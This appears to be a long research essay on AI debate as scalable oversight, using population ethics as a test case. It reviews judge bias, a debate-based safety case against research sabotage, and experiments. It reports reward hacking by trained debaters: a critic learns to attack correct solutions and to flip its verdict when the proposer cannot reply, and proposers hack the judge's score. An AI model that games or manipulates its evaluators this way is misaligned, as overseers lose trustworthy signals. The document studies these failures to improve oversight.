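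Alice can continue the debate by asking for a principle that explains why Addition fails. Bob suggests that what matters is average welfare. She replies that adding one person in misery, at −10, to world A would lower the average to 89.9, while adding 1,000 people at 80 would lower it to 85, so his principle implies that adding the miserable person is better. Bob then suggests that a new life improves the world only if it is above 5, and that each life counts for its distance from that level. But on this view eleven new lives at 4 count for −11 and a single miserable life at −5 counts for −10, so adding the miserable life is again better. Bob can accept this result, or he can say that he is surer that Addition is false than he is of any principle. Either way, the judge has to decide how bad yet another conclusion seems.

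Leiter Reports (2017), a philosophy blog, quotes an article about David Chalmers, who thinks philosophical debates generally end in contested intuitions. In his view, observation and experiment can compel scientists to agree on big questions, but philosophers rely on argument, which does not compel agreement.

The result of such a debate can depend on where it stops. Suppose that 80% of judges would say that Z is not better than A if asked directly, and that 70% would accept Addition if they considered it alone. A debate that ends with the original question then rewards Bob 80% of the time, while one that works down to Addition rewards Alice 70% of the time, even though the judges' beliefs are the same. Recursive debate shows the judge only the final claim, so it hides the conclusion that would make many judges reject Addition. A judge who sees the whole debate can weigh the premise against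 the conclusion, but this is the hardest part of the philosophy, and the judge has to do it without much help from either debater.

### What a verdict would mean

Some philosophers treat intuitions as evidence. On their view, the intuition that A is better than Z is a bit like a reading from an instrument: it may be wrong, but it gives us some reason to believe that A is better. A judge's verdict is then a measurement, and the trainer can reduce the noise by asking more judges. If 101 independent judges are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if a bias makes each of them right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time. The typical vote is about 61 to 40 in both cases, so the trainer cannot tell from the votes whether the majority is reliable. Huemer suspects that a bias of this kind affects intuitions about the Repugnant Conclusion,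 because people are bad at imagining how much good a vast number of lives would contain.

Others follow John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, in which you adjust both your general principles and your judgements about particular cases until they fit together. On this view, a verdict on Addition alone is of little use, because whether to accept Addition depends on what else it commits you to. A verdict from a judge who has seen all four claims is more useful, but the judge may still revise it after more thought, and the trainer would want to know the view the judge would eventually settle on.

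Even that might not be enough, since people who start from different convictions can reach different conclusions. Suppose four judges have each reached a consistent position by giving up a different one of the four claims. Each claim then has the support of three judges. A model that learned to side with the majority on each claim would accept all four, a position that no judge holds and that cannot be true.

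A third view is that there is no truth about whether Z is better than A. A verdict then reports the judge's attitude, and a model trained on such verdicts learns the judges' attitudes. The trainer may want this, but it makes judge hacking harder to define. The judge can still be wrong about the facts, the logic or what she would think after more reflection, but she cannot be wrong about Addition. And if a debater changes the judge's mind, he also changes the attitude that her verdict was supposed to report.

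### What the debate safety case asks of human judges

A safety case is a developer's argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a certain setting. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, including Geoffrey Irving (2025), outline one for an AI research agent that works inside an AI company and might sabotage its research, for example by producing false results. The developer would train the agent through debate and keep training it while it was in use.

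Nobody can check the agent's answers directly, so Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary process too large to run. It would produce every possible argument and counterargument and ask a human to judge the end of every branch. Debate is supposed to reach the same answers with less work. The safety case therefore depends on the imaginary process giving true answers. That requires what they call "good human input", meaning that human judgements reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions that reach the judge. Irving made the same point in an online comment, writing that systematic human bias can break the full process however well debate approximates it.

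In the sketch, a model simulates the human judge, because training needs far more verdicts than people could give. The condition therefore requires both the human's systematic error and the simulation's systematic departure from the human to be small. Random errors matter much less, because they should average out over many debates.

Buhl and colleagues suggest trial debates as evidence for the first part. In mathematics, a developer could compare human verdicts with the correct answers, but judges who do well in mathematics may not do well elsewhere. Where no answers are available, the developer could at least check whether the verdicts look reasonable and whether the judges fall for known biases, though this would miss undiscovered ones. Buhl and colleagues do not know how low the systematic error must be, and they expect good human input to be among the hardest parts of the safety case.

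They restrict the agent to conceptual and empirical questions about AI research and exclude those that involve value judgements, partly because they expect less moral and emotional bias in AI research. So the sketch doesn't claim to cover the debate about worlds A and Z, and it couldn't, because the disagreement about Addition is not random error. If 70% of judges accept Addition today, another thousand debates will produce roughly the same split, and the average reward will still favour it whether or not those judges are right.

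One danger they describe for technical arguments would probably be worse in philosophy. A debater might use a term in different senses in different subclaims, so that an invalid argument looks valid, and a judge who sees only one branch would not notice. "A life worth living" is easy to use this way. When Alice defends Addition, she can describe modest but contented lives that anyone would be happy to add. When she compares Z with A+, the same phrase has to cover lives at 1 and 2, which may be dreary throughout. Cross-examination could expose the shift, but prover-estimator debate, the sketch's example, doesn't include it.

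### Wei Dai's objection

Wei Dai, a computer engineer, has long argued that AI safety depends on philosophy more than most researchers assume. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), he describes philosophy as what people do with questions they have no established method for answering. When a machine-learning system receives an input unlike anything in its training, it extrapolates more or less at random, but people can sometimes notice that a question is new to them, feel confused and stop to think.

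One of Dai's examples is "torture vs dust specks", a thought experiment about whether it is worse for one person to suffer prolonged torture or for an unimaginably large number of people to each get a speck of dust in one eye. Nobody has experience with choices like that. Dai thinks philosophical reasoning may be able to extend our values to such cases in a principled way, but only very slowly, as some philosophical problems have been open for thousands of years.

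He contrasts philosophy with mathematics, where a proof can end a dispute. A philosophical debate may never be over, however many rounds it runs. He compares it to a computer that can revise its output any number of times. If the problem is solvable, the output will eventually be correct and stop changing, but someone watching the screen never knows whether that has already happened. Ending a debate after a fixed number of rounds is like reading the screen at an arbitrary moment, when the output may still be wrong.

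Dai also divides philosophical reasoning into three activities: people propose ideas and arguments, evaluate them, and gradually change how they do both as they learn. He thinks a model might learn to imitate the evaluation, and that developers would then be tempted to use it to search for the "best" arguments. Debate training with a simulated judge is close to what he describes. The debaters are trained to propose whatever wins, and a judge that stays fixed during training never learns from their arguments. Dai concedes that this could turn out well, but he doesn't see how anyone could be confident of that without understanding philosophical reasoning much better.

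A commenter on the post proposed building a series of increasingly good models of philosophical reasoning and checking them against each other and against human reasoning held out of training. If the models kept agreeing that an answer was at least not disastrous, developers could gain some confidence in it. Dai replied that the models might all fail on a class of problems that nobody had tested for because nobody knew it existed.

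He raised the issue again in May 2025, in the online discussion of the safety case. He worried that debate would push judges "out of distribution", into conditions unlike those in which their judgement is known to work, either by accident or because a debater wanted it to happen. Someone replied that the sketch keeps deployment questions similar to training questions and retrains the models continually. Dai said the problem could arise during training too. A judge might give a confused answer to a type of question they had never considered, need a very long time to think, or hear an argument that works on them the way a jailbreak prompt works on a chatbot.

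Irving broadly agreed. He hoped to find protocols that report uncertainty when the questions reaching the judge are too different from ordinary ones. He acknowledged that a protocol that did this too often would not be competitive, meaning that developers would get more done with less cautious methods. He also suggested replacing some human judgements with formal theories. Dai objected that nobody can quickly become confident in a formal theory of a philosophical subject. He gave two examples of theories that looked good at first but later turned out to have flaws: decision theory, the study of rational choice, and Solomonoff induction, a mathematical ideal of learning from evidence.

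Irving replied that such theories can still be useful, just as Newton's physics is useful despite being false. Physicists noticed where Newton's theory started to fail long before they had relativity to replace it. Debaters might likewise be able to show that a question falls outside the range where our current theories can be trusted, even if the judge could never follow the theory that would answer it. The models would then know answers that people couldn't use, which Irving admitted is acceptable only if people can manage without them.

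This suits the population debate fairly well. When the same 1,000 people exist in both worlds and everyone is better off in one of them, nearly all moral theories agree that it is better. They disagree when the number of people changes. A debater could argue that Addition is one of the cases where they disagree, and a judge could accept this without taking a view on Z. But Dai doubted that we can describe the range in which our philosophical theories are right, and he thought that an AI system relying on Newton's physics in place of human judgement would be a disaster, especially if it had adversaries. He also thinks that people easily accept wrong philosophical ideas and are hard to talk out of them. He hopes that humanity will still make progress if left alone, but suspects the process is too fragile to survive much outside pressure.

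Another commenter thought that Dai had merged two problems. Some questions have a true answer that takes a lot of computation to find. The commenter saw these as a real difficulty for debate, but one that will also arise in technical subjects, probably sooner, and thought researchers should look for solutions that work in any subject. Other questions have no true answer, and people can only deliberate about what they want. The commenter put ethics and decision theory in this group, and agreed that choosing the wrong kind of deliberation could waste most of the value of the future, but considered this a separate problem from making debate work.

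The distinction helps someone designing a protocol, who can reasonably start with the truths that take a lot of work to establish. It helps much less in deciding whether to reward a model for winning philosophical debates, because the trainer would have to take a side on moral realism just to sort the questions. Even if the commenter is right about ethics, the judge's state of mind matters, because a confused or manipulated judge is no better at discovering what she wants than at discovering what is true. Dai has since written that agreement about values probably requires a breakthrough in our understanding of how to deliberate, one so convincing that everyone accepts it, and he invited other ideas.

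In the same discussion, one commenter doubted that two superhuman debaters would end up explaining subtle truths to the judge, and expected them to compete to manipulate the judge instead. One of the paper's authors was also unsure, but thought recursive debate would favour honesty because a debater can lose on a single inconsistency and can't hide it among many other claims. This is a fair point about a debater who is lying about an experiment, but it is weaker in the population debate, where Alice and Bob can both be consistent.

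### Letting the critic overrule the judge

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025) presents the proposal for dealing with human error that Irving had said was forthcoming. It assumes that humans are wrong on at most a small share of questions, ε, but that nobody knows which ones. The critic, Bob, may declare certain questions unreliable and replace the human's answers to them with any others, as long as he rejects no more than a share ε of all questions. If ε is 1%, he can reject at most ten out of every thousand. With debaters of unlimited ability, Alice wins exactly when she has an argument that survives any set of errors within that limit.

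The protocol saves a copy of Bob at the start of the debate and asks the copy about each question separately, so that Bob can't change his mind about which questions to reject. Cross-examination uses the same device. The copy must have worked out a great deal in advance, and the post doesn't claim to have solved this problem.

A harder problem is whether "all questions" means the questions people normally face or the ones trained debaters end up putting to the judge. According to the post, these may be very different. People could be right about 99% of ordinary questions while the debaters steer almost every debate into the remaining 1%. Bowkis and colleagues see a similar risk in research by AI agents, whose mistakes may not resemble those people make.

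Neither meaning works well for the Repugnant Conclusion. Comparisons between populations of different sizes are surely far less than 1% of the moral questions people normally face. If the limit applies to ordinary questions, Bob can reject all such comparisons and rewrite the answers in his favour. Alice could then never win by relying on Addition or, if the roles were reversed, on the claim that Z is not better than A, so the protocol would not settle the question for either side. A commenter noticed the same effect in a computing example, where the answers relevant to one program are so small a share of all answers that Bob can reject them all.

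If the limit applies to the questions that come up in debates, and the debates are about population ethics, Bob can reject only 1% of the population comparisons. The protocol would then protect against a few odd mistakes but not against a bias that affects all the comparisons. Returning no answer is the safer failure, and perhaps the right response to the question, but a trainer could not use it to teach a model which arguments in population ethics are good.

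Another commenter asked how anyone could find the right value for ε when many of the questions have no known answers. One suggestion was to compare ordinary human answers with those of larger, more expert teams that take more time. This gives an estimate if the experts are more accurate, which is disputed in philosophy. The other was to raise ε until the system stops making progress on its task and then lower it slightly, though the person who suggested this conceded that it sets ε by what is useful rather than by what is safe.

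### Do philosophers make better judges?

The obvious remedy for unreliable judges is to hire experts. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested whether professional philosophers are less influenced than other people by the order in which they read hypothetical moral cases. They gave the cases in different orders to philosophers, other academics and people outside universities.

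Some of the cases were versions of the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one version, you can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person, and in another you can stop it only by pushing someone into its path. People who read the pushing case first are more likely to judge the two alike. The order affected the philosophers about as much as it affected everyone else. It also affected which general principles they endorsed afterwards, such as the doctrine of double effect, which says that causing harm as a side effect can be permissible even when causing the same harm as a means to an end is not.

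Schwitzgebel and Cushman followed this with *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015). They made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to consider different versions of the case and ways of describing it. The delay did not reduce the order effects. Philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion or were experts on the specific issue were no less affected. Their choices also shifted when the experimenters described the same outcomes in terms of lives saved instead of lives lost.

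The philosopher Regina Rini objected to this kind of test in *How Not to Test for Philosophical Expertise* (2015). Philosophers already know the trolley problem and most other people don't, so the two groups are doing different tasks, and comparing them reveals little about whether philosophers have better intuitions. Philosophers might still do better on unfamiliar cases. But for a debate judge, the comparison with laypeople matters less than whether factors irrelevant to the question change the verdict at all, and such factors did change the philosophers' judgements.

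Order effects can become a systematic error in debate because Alice and Bob choose which case to bring up first. If opening with a certain case wins more verdicts, training will teach both of them to open with it whenever it helps their side. If the order were random, the effect would push some verdicts one way and some the other, which is the harmless kind of error that Buhl and colleagues expect to cancel out. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues give a related warning that evaluators' biases can cause systematic error in scalable oversight.

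A trainer could hold every debate twice, with the cases in opposite orders, and give no reward when the verdict changed. This would work against order effects because Schwitzgebel and Cushman have already found them. It would not help with a bias that only the debaters had discovered.

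## Experiments with judges on questions that have known answers

When researchers already know the answer to a question, they can catch a judge's errors, including those caused by a bias nobody has thought of. Several teams have therefore used such questions to compare judges' accuracy with and without a debate. In these experiments, the researchers only tell people or models to argue, and do not use the verdicts to train the debaters.

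### Debates about a hidden story

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) describes how this work began. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues had people argue for opposing answers to hard reading-comprehension questions. Debates of one or two turns did not make judges significantly more accurate. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues found that debate helped when the debaters were skilled humans, but not when they were GPT-4.

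Michael and colleagues let the debaters read a text that the judge could not see. This setup, called information asymmetry, is an easy way to make a judge less expert than the debaters.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues got the same design to work with model debaters. Each question was about a science-fiction story and had one right answer and one tempting wrong one. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo read the story and argued for opposite answers over three rounds. They could quote from the story, and a program marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text. The judge saw only the debate and was told to trust only verified quotations.

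Without help, model judges were right 48% of the time and people 60%. After a debate, the figures were 76% and 88%. After consultancy, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time, they were 54% and 78%. A model judge that could read the story scored about 92%, so debate closed much of the gap for model judges.

Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the debaters were by using different models and best-of-N, which draws several drafts of an argument and keeps the one that another model rates as most persuasive. More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, because the extra skill helped the side with the right answer more than the side with the wrong one. More persuasive consultants, however, misled the judge more often.

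This is some of the best evidence that rewarding persuasion can favour the truth. But the debater with the right answer had two advantages. The models' earlier training had already inclined them towards honesty, which may have made them worse at defending falsehoods. The story also contained passages that supported the right answer, and the judge could trust these without reading the rest. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verified quotations, the other debater could have made up a different story that supported the wrong answer.

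Philosophy has no clear counterpart to the story. If Alice quotes Parfit accurately in the debate about worlds A and Z, the judge learns what Parfit thought about adding lives that are barely worth living, but not whether he was right. She can describe a thought experiment that supports Addition, but Bob can invent one against it. The judge settles the matter by their own intuition, which neither debater can look up.

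Some parts of a philosophical debate resemble the reading task. A judge who has never come across world A+ learns something when Alice describes it. A debater can also cite evidence about how pigs respond to injury, or show that a principle about average welfare has an absurd implication. On these points the debaters may know more than the judge, and the judge could check what they say. This would probably help the judge see that the dispute depends on Addition, but not decide whether Addition is true.

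### When the judge can see everything

Kenton and colleagues (2024) compared tasks in which only the debaters could see a text with tasks in which the judge saw everything the debaters saw but was a weaker model. They used nine sets of questions, including mathematics, logic and science, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debaters and four models as judges.

When the judge could not see the text, debate helped every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, but giving the judge the text helped more. When nothing was hidden, GPT-3.5 did better after a debate than when it answered alone, and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference. Gemma 7B did worse, perhaps because it was too weak to follow the arguments. Gemini 1.5 Pro also did worse when it judged debates between copies of itself.

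Debate beat consultancy on every type of task. Kenton and colleagues concede that consultancy is an easy baseline to beat, since the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. Neither longer debates nor best-of-N helped. They call the best-of-N result a mildly negative sign for training, because best-of-N approximates training with less compute.

They also looked at what happens when the debater chooses its side, as it would in training. They asked the debater model each question directly, then picked out the existing debates in which it had argued for the answer it gave. On the text-only tasks with nothing hidden, the model's direct answer was right 84% of the time.

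A consultant that chose its own side convinced judges about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. When an opponent argued back, judges noticed wrong answers much more often but also rejected more right ones. Overall accuracy was no better than with the consultant, and for some judges it was worse.

Even so, the debate could be more useful for training. Suppose a proposer answers 84 of 100 questions correctly, and a judge who hears only the proposer accepts all 100 answers. That judge is right 84 times. A judge who also hears a critic might accept 72 of the right answers and reject 8 of the 16 wrong ones, which makes it right only 80 times. But the first judge rewards right and wrong answers equally, so its decisions can't train the proposer to be more accurate. The second judge accepts 86% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones, so its decisions favor right answers in training.

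### Critics that are better than the judge

Elasky and colleagues let the critic choose its side too. The proposer solves a problem, and the critic says whether it agrees with the solution and why. The judge sees the problem, the solution and both sets of arguments, and decides whether the solution is correct. In the consultancy condition, the proposer defends its own solution.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test in which the solver must work out a rule from a few examples of coloured grids. They paired each debater model with a weaker judge from the same family. In a 2026 update, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, they added mathematics.

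The main measure is macro-F1, which averages two scores between 0 and 1, one for how well the judge identifies correct solutions and one for how well it identifies incorrect ones. If a proposer is right 60% of the time, a judge that accepts every solution has an accuracy of 60% but a macro-F1 of only 0.375, because it never identifies an incorrect solution.

| Task | Debaters / judge | Debate | Consultancy | Solution alone |
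|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.906 | 0.766 | 0.719 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.773 | 0.615 | 0.621 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.833 | 0.692 | 0.661 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.791 | 0.777 | 0.789 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.739 | 0.741 | 0.729 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.690 | 0.535 | 0.641 |
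| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.746 | 0.682 | 0.750 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.575 | 0.541 | 0.625 |

In code and logic, debate beat consultancy in three of the five pairings and made no significant difference in the other two. In mathematics, it beat consultancy in two of three pairings. Most of the gain came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions. The size of the gain is less certain, because the difference for the large Qwen models in code fell from 14 points to about 7 when the judge was given a simpler prompt.

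The last column compares debate with showing the judge the solution and having nobody defend it. This comparison is less favourable to debate, which is clearly better in only four of the eight pairings. For the gpt-oss models in mathematics, the judge did worse with consultancy than with the solution alone, and debate only brought it back to that level. In that case, a trainer who already has a model grade solutions alone would gain nothing from adding a critic.

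Elasky and colleagues looked for something that would predict which pairings benefit. One measure fit the code and logic results: how much better the critic was than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. The critic was clearly better in the three pairings that benefited. It was about as good as the judge in the two that did not, so the judge had nothing to gain by listening. Every debater model was better at checking solutions than at producing them, so that could not explain the difference.

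For debate to help, the judge also had to check what the critic said. In the gpt-oss pairing, the judge did its own check in 82% of its correct verdicts in consultancy, but in only 31% in debate. Once a critic had spoken, the judge tended to summarise the disagreement instead of working through the problem. In the pairings that benefited from debate, the judge nearly always did some checking. There were only five pairings, and both requirements failed in the same two, so it is impossible to say which matters more.

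But these rates cover only correct verdicts, so they do not show what happens when the critic is wrong. In the update, Elasky and colleagues report that the large Qwen judge's recall (roughly, the share of cases it labelled correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. They suspect that judges mostly accept the critic's opinion without scrutiny. Removing the rebuttals also made almost no difference on the pairings that benefited, so a single critique produced nearly all of the benefit.

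One commenter on the update objected that the setup was a grader with some extra help rather than adversarial debate, because the critic can agree with a correct solution and gets no reward for winning. In debate training, a critic that earns 1 − r has a reason to attack correct solutions too, and a judge that defers to it would be easy to exploit. The commenter also worried that macro-F1 favours debate by penalising judges who usually say yes. Elasky and colleagues recalculated the results with measures that avoid this problem. The gains remained, but the gain for the large Qwen models in mathematics shrank from about 15 points to 6.

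### Judges who already have an opinion

Carro and colleagues tested judges who might already believe something false. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments, such as quantum computers and images of black holes. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the two statements in three short rounds.

Each participant first gave an opinion on the general topic, such as whether anyone has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. They then chose between two specific statements: that the United States restricted an existing market when it banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, or that it funded exploratory research and gave up when the idea proved unworkable. After reading the debate, they chose again.

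The study had 507 participants, but the main result comes from the 92 who each read one debate and answered the same question before and after it. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Nineteen people switched from the false statement to the true one, and four switched the other way. Among 80 people who questioned a single adviser instead, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) had found a similar contrast with claims about COVID-19, where accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with a single adviser.

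The judges did improve, but they ended only slightly better than chance. They got 53 of 92 questions right, and random guessing would have got about 46. The people who read debates started ten points below those who had an adviser, so they had more room to improve, and the difference between the two groups' final scores is small enough to be luck.

Prior beliefs made a large difference to people's final accuracy. Accuracy rose from 62% to 70% among those who were right about the general topic, and from 20% to 44% among those who were wrong about it. Debate helped the mistaken group more, but they still chose the false statement more often than the true one after reading it. Neither change is statistically significant on its own, as each group had fewer than 50 people.

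Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question about the same topic. For example, someone who had read about the 1970s ban might be asked whether a supersonic aircraft that crashed in 2000 was on a commercial flight or a test flight. Participants were right 58% of the time. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that reading a debate also helps people answer related questions, but the result is not significantly better than guessing.

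The debates probably worked mainly by supplying facts. In the example about supersonic flight, one debater points out that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976. The rules require each debater to argue consistently with a true or false view of the whole topic, so the other has to maintain that no such aircraft ever worked. A participant who vaguely remembers Concorde can settle the matter at once, but there is no similar fact to remember when deciding whether Addition is true.

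Model judges already knew most of the facts, and debate helped them much less. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that was not quite significant. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack, rather than when they have to revise a belief. That would make debate less useful in philosophy, where judges often have all the relevant information and still disagree.

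In an experiment on models' prior beliefs, some judges were instructed to hold a true or a false view of the topic. Claude Sonnet 4 with a false view was right 13% of the time before the debate and 8% after it. Gemini 2.5 Pro with a false view improved, but only from 4% to 20%. The judges were also instructed to change their minds if the debate gave them strong enough reasons, so a model that kept its view may just have been playing the assigned role.

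Using more judges generally improved accuracy for people but not for models. When Carro and colleagues grouped human judges in threes and took the majority verdict, accuracy rose from 43% before the debate to 63% after it. Letting people also discuss the question did not improve accuracy further. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 that had to reach a consensus, discussion reduced accuracy from 49% to 44%. Judges in the minority changed their answer 54% of the time, compared with 5% for judges in the majority. Discussion did raise accuracy from 58% to 64% in panels of seven that mixed different models and personas.

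### Using these results without an answer key

Elasky and colleagues advise anyone who wants to use debate for rewards to check first that the critic is better than the judge on the relevant kind of question. For programming problems, a trainer can do this by running both on a sample with known answers. In population ethics, a trainer could measure how often the critic and the judge disagree, but could not tell which is right more often.

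The same problem affects the link between persuasion and truth. Khan and colleagues could measure how persuasive a debater was by counting its wins, but they needed to know the answers to show that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate. In debates about Addition, a trainer could count wins but couldn't check whether the judges were right.

A trainer might instead keep only the verdicts that judges are confident about. In the experiments by Khan and colleagues, people who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right 94% of the time. Carro and colleagues found the same pattern, but weaker. This filter only helps if confident judges are more likely to be right, however, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the philosophers they tested were no less affected by the order of the cases when they said their opinions were stable.

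Khan and colleagues kept only questions for which every reader with unlimited time had picked the right answer and called it unambiguous. This is sensible for a test of judges, but it removes every question on which well-informed people disagree, such as whether to accept the Repugnant Conclusion. In most of these experiments, the judge also had to choose between two answers, one of which was right. No debater could argue that the question was ill-posed or that nobody knows the answer, so the experiments didn't test whether judges can recognise when such an argument is justified.

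One could still try Carro and colleagues' design on a philosophical question. They considered using subjective questions, but point out that a change in judges' beliefs would not show that their judgement had improved. Suppose 92 people read a debate about worlds A and Z, and 19 then switched to Alice's side and 4 to Bob's. The experiment on scientific claims produced the same numbers, and that result counted as an improvement because the 19 had moved to a statement the researchers knew was true.

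## Experiments that train models to win debates

In the experiments with judges, the debaters never learned from the verdicts, so they couldn't discover which arguments a particular judge falls for. A model trained on the verdicts can argue before the same judge thousands of times and repeat whatever wins. Several teams have run such training, or a simpler approximation of it, on questions with known answers, where they can tell whether the model is becoming more accurate or only more convincing.

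### Early attempts with a hidden story

In a 2023 progress update from Anthropic, Radhakrishnan described training models to debate questions about a story that the judge could not see. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) report in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* that this training did not make the judge significantly more accurate. When they trained models on the same task themselves, the judge's accuracy improved slightly.

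Arnesen and colleagues used copies of Llama3-8B, a small open model, as debaters. They first trained the model to imitate transcripts of debates between people and between GPT-4 models. They then sampled pairs of speeches for the same side of a debate, estimated how confident the judge would be after each one, and trained the model to favour the better speech. For the judge, they fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo on human verdicts. Without this fine-tuning, GPT-4-Turbo agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time, even though the consultant argued for the right answer only half the time.

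Training the debaters raised judge accuracy by four percentage points, while training consultants produced no such gain. In a further test, the judge read together the speeches of two consultants who had argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's work. This closed most of the accuracy gap between consultancy and debate, so the judge seems to have gained more from seeing both cases than from the debaters' replies. However, judge accuracy in this setup did not rise as the consultants became more persuasive.

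The experiment could not show whether training makes a model's own answers more accurate, because each debater had to defend an answer it was given. The debaters' main advantage was their access to the story, since GPT-4-Turbo is otherwise a stronger model than Llama3-8B. The 2026 experiments are closer to the original proposal because they let the proposer choose its own answer and they measure proposer accuracy.

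### A critic that attacked correct answers

Kenton and colleagues compare their study with a smaller experiment from the same year, in which researchers trained the open model Qwen3-30B to play both proposer and critic on competition mathematics problems. The judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model. In the short version of the debate, the proposer gave a solution and the critic attacked it. The long version added a reply from the proposer and a second turn for the critic. Each turn was limited to 768 tokens, or somewhat over 500 words.

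Proposer accuracy on new problems rose in every run. With the Llama judge, final accuracy in the debate runs was between that of a proposer trained without a critic and that of one trained on verifiable rewards, as the researchers had hoped.

But after about 50 steps of training on the long version, the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language, whether or not it contained a mistake. It had also learned to call a solution correct in its first turn and condemn it in its last, when the proposer could no longer reply. When Qwen3-30B itself was the judge, the same thing happened more slowly and less severely.

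Even if the judge rejects most solutions, the proposer could keep improving as long as the judge accepts correct ones more often than wrong ones, because correct solutions then earn more reward on average. The training method compared eight attempts at each problem with one another, so the proposer learned from which attempts did better than the rest, not from how many the judge accepted. But if the critic persuades the judge to reject everything, all eight attempts earn the same reward and the proposer has nothing to learn from.

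The researchers regard the rise in accuracy as tentative because it comes from a single random seed and they put more work into the prompts for debate than into those for the version without a critic. They attribute the critic's behaviour to the rules of the debate, under which the critic gained from any rejection, lost nothing by being dishonest and always spoke last. A trainer could penalise critiques that the proposer shows to be spurious, or have both sides give final statements at the same time. The researchers do not know whether such changes would solve the problem or lead the critic to use subtler tricks.

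### Choosing the best of many critiques

Training runs are expensive and hard to interpret, so in 2026 Arcadia Alignment, a research group that works on scalable oversight, used best-of-N sampling instead. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. It could also write 20 rebuttals to each critique, for a total of more than 52,000 texts and a cost of about $500 per question. The proposer's score was the probability that a weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B in most tests, gave to "yes" when asked whether the solution was correct.

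Suppose N solutions are ranked by score, with the worst at rank 1, and the proposer draws n of them at random (possibly drawing the same one twice) and keeps the best. The chance that it keeps the solution at rank r is

(r/N)^n − ((r − 1)/N)^n.

The proposer keeps the highest-scoring solution it draws, so the best of 50 solutions has a 2% chance of being chosen with one draw and about an 18% chance with ten. The critic draws critiques and keeps the one that leaves the solution with the lowest score. Arcadia Alignment could strengthen the proposer or the critic separately by changing the number of draws for that side only, which is difficult to do in training.

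The 28 questions were programming problems, proofs in Lean and ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. On the programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone raised the proposer's win rate but lowered its accuracy, so it was hacking the judge. Adding a critic lowered its win rate and raised its accuracy. On the puzzles, selection raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points even without a critic. Adding a rebuttal helped further on the programming problems and puzzles but hurt on the proofs. Letting Sonnet think for longer helped less than debate on the programming problems and puzzles, but more on the proofs.

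Selecting stronger critiques made no clear difference to proposer accuracy on any of the three tasks. A follow-up comment on the post suggests this is because averaging the judge's score over many ordinary critiques helped a lot, while picking the most damaging critique added little, except on programming problems with a rebuttal. If so, much of the benefit came from a steadier score rather than stronger critiques.

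Results on some questions differed from the averages. On five of the ten programming problems, stronger critiques did help, because the critic found an input for which the program gave the wrong output. On another problem, no critique contained a valid example of such an input, and selecting the most damaging critique made the proposer less accurate.

One critique that Arcadia Alignment presents as a success is mistaken. Sonnet had proposed a formula for how many steps a random walker takes, on average, to visit every point in a network. The critic tested it on three points in a row, with the walker starting in the middle. The formula gives 6, and the critic claimed that the right answer is 4. The judge then gave the solution practically no chance of being correct. The right answer is 5, because the walker takes one step to reach one end and an average of four more to get from there to the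 other end. The judge was right to reject the solution, but the critic's argument was wrong. This does little harm if the trainer only wants correct programs, but it would matter much more if the aim were to teach a model to reason well.

Best-of-N selection also starts afresh for each question, so unlike a model in training, the proposer cannot discover a trick on one question and reuse it on the others. Arcadia Alignment warns that real training may favour tricks that work on any question, and a proposer did find one in the next experiment.

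### Google DeepMind's training runs

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to play both Alice, the proposer, and Bob, the critic. The judge was a smaller, fixed model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students, and the judge could solve about 67% of them by itself. The debaters' model started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

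In the main version, Alice writes a solution, Bob writes a critique, and the judge votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct. In the baseline, the judge votes after reading only Alice's solution. Both debaters can reason privately before writing. The team held out half of the problems from training to measure progress.

To detect judge hacking, they tracked how closely the judge's verdicts matched the correct answers, using the Matthews correlation coefficient:

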